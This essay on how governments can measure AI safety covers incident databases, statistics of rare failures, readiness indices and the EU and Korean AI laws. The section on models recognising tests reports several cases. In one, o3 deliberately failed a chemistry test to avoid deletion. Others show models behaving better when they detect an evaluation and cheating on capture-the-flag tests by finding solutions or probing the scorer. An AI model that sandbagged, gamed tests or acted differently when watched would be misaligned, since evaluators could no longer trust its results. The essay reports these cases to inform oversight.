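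Counting outputs is reasonable where research has linked them to outcomes. Health ministries count measles vaccinations because decades of studies have shown how well the vaccine prevents measles. Nobody has established how many wrongful decisions or cyberattacks a model evaluation prevents, so the number of evaluations is a much weaker guide to safety.

### Reported incidents

The most obvious outcome measure is the number of incidents in which AI caused harm. Suppose 100 public bodies report such incidents to a national register, and three years later 300 do.

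| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 90 |
| Reporting bodies | 100 | 300 |
| Reports per body | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An opposition member could say that incidents have more than doubled, and the minister could reply that the rate has fallen by a quarter. Both would have the arithmetic right, but neither figure alone shows whether AI became safer. The 200 new bodies might be small and hardly use AI. If the original 100 filed 60 of the 90 reports, their rate rose from 0.40 to 0.60 reports per body while the overall average fell. That rise might only mean that their staff had learned to spot faults.

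The register would be more useful if it tracked the same 100 bodies over time and showed their number of reports per AI-assisted decision. A body that went from 1,000 to 10,000 such decisions a year could file twice as many reports and still have become much safer per decision. Neither change would help if staff were afraid to report.

### What incident databases can detect

Most countries have no such register, so researchers rely on press reports, such as those collected in the crowd-sourced AI Incident Database. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But AI use and journalists' interest in AI also grew steeply in those years, so the increase does not show that any given system became more dangerous.

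The OECD's monitor is more systematic. It separates incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event.
2. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
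3. The models then sort the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model fills in the country, the type of harm and the severity, using three of the articles.
5. Software compares each new event with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

The OECD monitor relies on news articles, so it misses many harms, because a single family's lost benefits would rarely make the news. The OECD does not verify the articles. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long scandal may be counted several times. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and began relabelling older entries. Until it finishes, a trend line that crosses that date mixes two methods. Even the daily number of incidents and hazards is unclear, because the methodology page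 gives about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some incidents. It plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which should help capture harms that journalists miss.

*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor's data, gives a real example of the 40-to-90 puzzle. The number of reported incidents is rising, but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. That is mildly reassuring, although the share depends on the amount of news about AI, not the amount of AI in use. If newspapers ran twice as many stories about product launches, the share would fall without anyone being safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, has a similar limitation. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage,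 so privacy incidents, for example, could become more common while their share declined.

AI incident databases built from news reports are useful for alerting officials to kinds of harm they had not considered. They are a poor basis for a national target, because a government could miss the target when its newspapers report more incidents, even if no more have occurred.

### Severity and rare failures

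An incident register is not much use if a wrongful arrest and a chatbot's mistake about opening hours each count as one incident. The remedy is to set a severity scale before the first report arrives, perhaps based on lost income, injury and death, and to publish a count for each level.

Very few incidents will fall into the most serious levels, which makes progress hard to measure. Suppose serious incidents drop from four one year to three the next. If the underlying average stayed at four a year, chance alone would produce three or fewer in 43 percent of years, so the drop is almost no evidence of improvement. A government would have to combine several years of data to see a trend, and the AI systems would have changed by then.

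A record of zero failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because some failures may not have happened yet. Suppose 50 independent deployments of an AI system see no serious failure. If each deployment fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is 5.8 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 6 percent. The record is therefore compatible with a system that never fails and with one that fails about once in 17 deployments.

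Bringing the bound down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deployments without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the deployments are independent and that somebody would notice a failure. If 50 offices use copies of only five models, and the serious flaws are in the models, the evidence is closer to five trials than to 50. With five trials, the upper bound is 45 percent. If staff notice only half of all failures, the original bound doubles to about 12 percent.

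For the worst risks, such as losing control of an advanced system, governments cannot wait for data on actual failures, because even one could be unacceptable. They have to use indirect evidence, including near misses, tests and the quality of safeguards.

### Assessments and repairs

The share of high-risk public systems that a government assesses before use is an output measure, but a better one than a plain count. If a government has 300 high-risk systems, 30 assessments cover only a tenth of them, which the count alone doesn't show.

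Officials can raise the share by classifying fewer systems as high-risk, or by submitting incomplete assessments, as the American agencies did for critical infrastructure. Reporting how many assessments led to a change or a rejection would also help. If 100 assessments led to neither, either the systems were excellent or the assessors were lenient, and a second team could find out which by redoing ten of them.

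Repair time is closer to an outcome because people remain exposed to a fault until somebody fixes it, but the choice of statistic matters. Suppose a supplier fixed six of ten reported faults in 10 days each, and the other four are still open after 200 days. If the ministry counts only completed repairs, the average repair time is an excellent-sounding 10 days, even though only 60 percent of the faults were fixed within 30 days.

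Both figures measure the time from when someone reports the fault. If a system gave wrong answers for two years before anyone complained, a repair in 10 days would look like good performance.

### When models recognise tests

Model tests avoid some of these problems, since testers can look for dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, O'Brien distinguishes two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as write code for a cyberattack. A model can deliberately fail these tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, and a model can behave better in them than it would in real use.

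Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, has already happened in an experiment. Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test that included a planted warning that any model with a high score would be deleted. According to O'Brien, o3 worked out all the correct answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

O'Brien also reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model recognised 80 percent of evaluations as evaluations, up from 72 percent for the previous version, but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Testers who rely on models to say when they suspect a test will therefore miss most cases.

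Newer models appear to consider almost constantly whether they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its tests of models before release. In 96 percent of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). The technical paper behind AISI's report, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that let humans oversee AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

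A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because without a direction readers cannot tell whether the test made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

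Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially. Giving the correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from giving an incorrect one.

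*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an informal experiment by peralice (2026), fits that finding better than it first appears to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs on an artificial task, but in only 7 percent when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The added line revealed what the test measured, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's study. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one model's response to one very obvious trap.

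A hypothetical calculation shows how much value a pass can lose. Suppose half of all models are unsafe. Safe models pass a certain test 95 percent of the time, and unsafe models pass it 20 percent of the time if they don't recognise it.

| | Unsafe models never recognise the test | They recognise it 80 percent of the time and then always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 percent | 84 percent |
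| Chance that a model is unsafe after a pass | 17 percent | 47 percent |
| Chance that a model is unsafe after a fail | 94 percent | 76 percent |

In the second column, a pass hardly moves the estimate from 50 percent, while a fail is still fairly strong evidence. If a government reports that 30 models passed its tests, readers learn much less than if it reports which models failed and what the developers did about it.

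Tests can also miss problems unrelated to recognition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access and wrote new tests based on those failures. Records from real use are therefore a necessary check on test results, and governments that buy AI systems could require suppliers to keep such records.

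### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to hack a target to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Finding the flag is easy to score, but it indicates hacking skill only if the model gets it by hacking the intended target. Some models instead searched the internet for the solution or probed the scoring software for it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for this behaviour tried to cheat at least some of the time. Staff read transcripts by hand to stop such shortcuts from inflating the published scores.

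Officials can do much the same without meaning to be dishonest. If a minister promises to halve reported incidents, managers have a reason to discourage reports by making the form longer. A 30-day repair target encourages suppliers to close a ticket on day 29 and open a new one when the fault returns. One defence is to publish a second figure that the trick would make worse. A ministry that reports repair times, for example, could also report how many faults came back within six months.

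### Scoring countries on readiness

Because harm is difficult to measure, several organisations score how well countries have prepared for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators in six groups. It defines readiness by arrangements that the public can verify, such as laws, institutions, standards and incident reporting. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

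That last result is the most relevant to outcome measures, because at least 17 of these governments lack the reporting arrangements needed to set a baseline for harm.

The AGILE index is broader. Zeng Yi, who also co-led the World Internet Conference's programme, heads the Chinese team that compiles it. The 2025 edition scores 40 countries on their level of AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Including the level of development in a governance score is questionable, because a country can gain points for having a strong AI industry, which may also expose its citizens to more risk. The index does use counts of recorded AI incidents as a sign of exposure, but these have the weaknesses of their source databases.

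All such indices leave out most of what happens after a government sets up its arrangements. A country gets credit for a testing institute whether its tests find serious faults or none. The makers usually acknowledge this. The World Internet Conference warns against reading its assessment as a ranking, and Adams and colleagues state that the Global Index on Responsible AI does not measure all AI activity in a country. Nobody knows whether countries with high scores suffer less harm, because nobody has comparable national figures on harm.

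### What pandemics and disasters can teach

Health officials have been able to test their preparedness scores this way. The World Health Organization introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Participation is voluntary. A country first scores itself, then a team of outside experts visits, questions officials and agrees a score from 1 to 5 on each indicator. The third edition has 56 indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. The visit is an advantage over the AI indices, which are based only on what a government makes public.

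In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared how 177 countries had fared in the pandemic, in a study published in *The Lancet*. Preparedness indices, including scores from the Joint External Evaluation, had no meaningful association with infection or death rates after adjusting for factors such as age. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly associated with lower infection rates. This doesn't show that laboratories are useless, and the next pandemic could favour different strengths. But the scores measured what countries were equipped to do, while much depended on whether leaders used the equipment and people followed the advice. An AI readiness score could fail in the same way if a government had an excellent testing institute but ignored its warnings.

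The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which UN member states adopted in 2015, measures losses as well as preparation. Three of its seven global targets show the range:

- **Deaths**: lower average disaster mortality per 100,000 people in 2020 to 2030 than in 2005 to 2015.
- **Economic loss**: reduce direct losses relative to world GDP by 2030.
- **Planning**: substantially increase the number of countries with disaster reduction strategies by 2020.

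The mortality target nearly meets the checklist's requirements for an outcome commitment. It has an indicator, a baseline period and a date, but does not specify the size of the reduction. Averaging over a decade reduces the influence of a single terrible year, and dividing by population accounts for population growth.

Even a decade is a short period for measuring rare events. The Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 230,000 people on 26 December 2004, less than a week before the baseline period began. Had the period started a year earlier, the baseline would have been higher and the target easier to meet, even if nobody had prepared any differently.

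AI is a harder case than either. A flood is visible, and officials mostly agree on which deaths it caused. When an AI system contributes to a missed diagnosis, the doctor, the hospital and the software all played a part, and the patient may never learn that AI was involved. AI systems also change quickly, so a ten-year average would combine failures of products that have little in common. Governments could still follow the example of separating loss targets from preparation targets, which makes it hard to present a new strategy as a reduction in harm.

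### Indicators a government could adopt

For common harms, the best available measure is an error rate estimated from a random sample of decisions, which does not depend on reports. A ministry can sample decisions in which it used AI and have experienced staff redo them without seeing the original result. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already estimates error in the benefit system by checking random samples of claims. If reviewers recheck 1,000 AI-assisted decisions and find 30 wrong, the estimated error rate is 3 percent, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. Reliably detecting a fall from 3 to 2 percent would take samples of roughly 3,800 decisions a year. That seems a modest number to recheck for a system that decides hundreds of thousands of claims.

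The ministry should do the same for decisions made without AI. An error rate of 3 percent is an improvement if officials working alone get 6 percent of decisions wrong, but not if they get 1 percent wrong.

The random sample and four other indicators would make a workable set.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in a random sample of AI-assisted decisions, next to the rate without AI | Whether ordinary errors are becoming rarer, even if nobody complains | Rare disasters, or harm outside the decisions in the sample |
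| Serious incidents per million AI-assisted decisions, from the same bodies each year | New kinds of harm, and large changes over several years | Whether a small change is real, or harm that nobody noticed |
| Share of high-risk public systems assessed before use, with the number changed or rejected | Whether the government checks its systems and acts on the results | Whether the assessors found the faults that matter |
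| Share of serious faults fixed within 30 days, with the number that return | How long people remain exposed after a report | How long the fault existed before the report |
| Share of models that fail tests their developers have not seen, with records from real use | Dangerous behaviour that developers need to correct | That a model which passes is safe |

Only the first two measure harm directly, and none gives a reliable estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. An independent auditor should draw the random sample and the statistics agency should publish the results, because the ministry that runs a system has the most to gain from a flattering figure.

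## Should safety commitments be in a strategy at all?

Random samples and independent auditors are of little use if nobody intended to carry out the strategy. Some critics think governments write these documents mainly to impress. Others would rather put safety requirements in binding law, and some object to fixed targets of any kind.

### Strategies as signals

One argument against measurable safety commitments is that a national AI strategy is a diplomatic statement rather than a work plan. Investors read it to learn whether the government will welcome their data centres, allies look for shared principles, and voters want to know that someone is in charge. A sentence such as "AI must be safe and trustworthy" can satisfy all of them without setting a deadline, and it leaves the government free to settle the details when it knows more. On this view, an evaluator who criticises the sentence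 for having no baseline has misunderstood its purpose.

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) gives this view its best scholarly support. It analyses strategy documents that China, France, Germany and the United States published between 2017 and 2021, and calls them a "hybrid of policy and discourse". All four countries broadly say that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, that rivals are pressing ahead, and that the nation needs its leaders to act. But the futures they describe differ. The German documents connect AI with manufacturing and ethical principles, while the Chinese ones present it as a tool for keeping social order. Such stories can attract investment and make it hard to change direction later, so a strategy could serve its purpose even if officials never carried out half of its actions.

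Some of a strategy's intended readers may also help to write it. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, an April 2026 article on the American law and policy site Just Security, gives several examples. Nigerian officials wrote that a Google report had "guided" their strategy. The report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which would bring business to Google's cloud division. Google also committed 2.1 million dollars to support the strategy. Germany's development agency and the World Economic Forum helped to develop Rwanda's policy. Zimbabwe's strategy, launched in March 2026, promises "computational sovereignty" but has no budget. UNESCO advised on it with money from an American foundation.

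The article's title overstates the influence of American technology companies. According to iAfrica, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft policies since January 2025 that identify dependence on these companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, a position the companies are unlikely to have dictated.

The signal view fits much of the prose in these documents, but not the sentences that assign money and duties. Canada's strategy gives 50 million dollars to a safety institute, and South Korea's intelligence service has until June 2027 to build a testbed. Bareis and Katzenbach also acknowledge that governments use strategies to allocate resources, and that politicians risk their reputations by making bold promises. Their point about reputation is theoretical, because they studied texts and did not measure whether any leader lost support over a missed AI promise.

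A signal is also informative only if it is hard to fake. Any government can write "safe AI", including a careless one, so an investor or ally learns nothing from the phrase. A promise to publish 12 test reports by a certain date is riskier because critics will count the reports. A government that wants others to believe it therefore has its own reason to be specific.

An evaluator can respect both views by grading each sentence separately instead of the whole document. Sentences that give a ministry a task or a budget are part of a programme and can be graded as commitments, but nobody needs to hold a minister to account for calling safety "paramount".

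The Just Security article ultimately proposes replacing "development-oriented" language with "specific, testable obligations", such as equal minimum wages for outsourced AI workers and independent safety audits of data-labelling operations. It cites the World Intellectual Property Organization, where reviewers in 2016 could not determine what the Development Agenda had achieved, partly because members disagreed about what "development" meant. However, most of the article's proposals would bind companies, so a government would need legislation to enforce them.

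### The case for law

A company can ignore a strategy without penalty. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the Commission's AI Office can fine companies within its remit and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of their average daily income or turnover until they comply. A law also survives a change of government unless the new government wins a vote to repeal it. A safety chapter in a strategy may do harm if it lets ministers look active while they delay legislation.

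This argument is strongest where the law has firm dates, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's most important dates.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
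| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk uses would have applied. The Council of the EU presented them as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and the changes leave the level of protection intact. Someone wrongly rejected by a recruitment system in early 2027, before the rules apply, would find that last claim hard to accept.

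One duty also became vaguer. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to "take measures to support" such knowledge, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. Many strategy commitments have the same weakness of requiring action but not a result.

The new ban shows that amendments can also add protection. The EU published the old dates, the new dates and its reasons in one place, which few governments do when they revise a strategy.

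South Korea's AI Basic Act has had an even less settled start. Parliament approved the first amendment in December 2025, before the Act took effect (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The Act came into force on 22 January 2026, but the US International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that compare the effect to "a regulatory moratorium".

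Companies also lack some of the details. The government released draft notices on the duties of high-impact AI operators and the safety of the most capable systems in March and July, but had not issued final versions by late October 2026, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, including 212 about transparency duties and 117 about which systems count as high-impact, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

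More changes are likely. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the national AI committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Busan Ilbo reports that a Korean business federation wants to replace the public disclosure of safety measures for high-impact AI with a duty to give the information to the companies that use the systems. Those companies might well learn more, but the public would lose its evidence of what safety measures are in place.

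### What a strategy can add to a law

Both laws mainly regulate those who develop, sell or use AI. They don't set how many models a safety institute will test next year, how many testers it will hire or when it will report. A government can put those targets in a strategy without waiting for parliament, and can raise them when it has more staff.

The European delay illustrates why such commitments matter. Companies needed authorities to supervise them as well as standards to follow, so much of the missing work fell to public bodies. National strategies could have assigned staff and set interim deadlines for that work. Deadlines alone might not have been enough, though, because the Act had already given member states until August 2025 to name their authorities, and some were late.

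A strategy can also take effect sooner than a law. Suppose the invented ministry, which uses 20 AI systems for benefit claims, is in an EU country. Under the amended Act, public-sector systems already in use before December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. If the ministry kept its promise to test all 20 systems by the end of 2028, claimants would benefit 19 months before the legal deadline.

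Law and strategy overlap, because a law can bind the state as well. *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련* (강, 2026) reports that South Korea's interior ministry has issued a rule, under a separate law on public-sector AI, on listing the AI services that public bodies use and publishing the list. A duty to keep such a list belongs in law, since every later promise about testing depends on the list. A target for the share of listed systems tested each year fits better in a strategy.

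### Do public targets change what governments do?

Climate policy offers some of the best evidence. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and estimated that each new climate law lowered annual carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78 percent during its first three years and by 1.79 percent after that. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year, a 0.78 percent cut is 780,000 tonnes.

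The results came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law, which supports putting safety commitments in law. The study covers climate laws in general, not only those with targets. Countries that pass many such laws may also have other reasons to cut emissions, and the effect of those reasons is hard to separate from the effect of the laws.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 shows how a legal target can put pressure on ministers. The government must set limits on emissions for five-year periods, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year, and ministers have to respond. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy was unlawful, because ministers had approved it without enough detail on how much each policy would contribute to meeting the limits. The government had to produce a fuller plan, and in 2024 the court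 found fault with that one too. The judges could compare the plan in the strategy with the target in the law. An AI law could work the same way if it required the government to publish a strategy with dated safety commitments and report on them every year.

In the early 2000s, ministers in England set limits on hospital waiting times, published each hospital's results and put managers' jobs at risk. Scotland had no equally tough regime. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared parts of the United Kingdom and found that the English targets shortened waits without apparent damage to other care. Targets can distort behaviour, as Goodhart's law predicts, but this result suggests they don't always.

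These findings apply only partly to AI. Emissions and waiting times have agreed units and regular figures, whereas harm from AI has neither. English hospital managers could lose their jobs and British ministers could lose in court, but a minister who misses a date in an AI strategy usually faces only awkward questions. The findings therefore support delivery commitments with public evidence and a named person accountable for them more than they support a numerical target alone for reducing harm. In the closest AI parallel, public criticism in 2022 of unmet US federal requirements preceded an executive order with clearer deadlines, though nobody has shown that the criticism led to the order.

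### Targets that age badly or cost too much

A five-year target for AI can be out of date before it falls due, and a poor country also risks being unable to keep its commitment. After a drought or a debt crisis, its finance ministry may have to close a new safety institute to keep clinics open. If a foreign donor funds the institute, the government could also be forced to break its commitment when the donor withdraws.

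If a country lacks the capacity to carry out its AI strategy, more safety targets would only add to the promises it cannot keep. Zimbabwe is a good example. According to Just Security, it ranks 149th of 193 in a UN index of online government, and 60 percent of its people have no internet access. *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI*, an opinion piece published by Zawya, calls AI strategies without the capacity to deliver "political theatre".

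Giving up on safety commitments would still be a poor answer. Tombe (2026) argues in *Priorities for Africa* that African countries are more exposed to harm from AI and have less infrastructure and influence to respond with. Governments with little money need commitments that are cheap and easy to change.

Review dates solve much of the problem of commitments becoming outdated. A commitment could read: "The ministry will test every AI system it uses on benefit claims by the end of 2028, and will review this target by 30 June 2027. If it publishes no review, the target stands." Without the last sentence, officials could skip the review and argue that the target had lapsed. Broad wording also helps, because a target for "every AI system" will still apply if the ministry replaces its chatbots with agents, whereas a target for "every chatbot" will not.

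Three cheap delivery commitments would give a poor country a start. The estimates below are illustrative and assume 20 ministries.

| Commitment | Work involved | Days in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of the AI systems that ministries use by the end of 2027, and update it yearly | 5 days per ministry, plus 20 to compile the list | 120 |
| From January 2028, sign no AI contract without a right to test the system and publish the results | Draft a standard clause and train buyers | 20 |
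| Publish the number of complaints about AI in public services every March | Collect and check ministries' records | 60 |
| Total | | 200 |

At eight hours a day, 200 days come to 1,600 hours, or one full-time post. If that post costs 40,000 US dollars a year, as assumed earlier for an AI tester, the government could do all this for less than 2 percent of what Google committed to Nigeria's strategy.

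The contract clause could cost more than the table suggests, because suppliers may raise their prices or refuse to sell. Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* says that African governments already shape AI through purchasing and data rules but share a lack of leverage. A small country that is alone in insisting on testing may lose a supplier. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse several neighbours that adopt the same clause, and the African Union could draft it for them.
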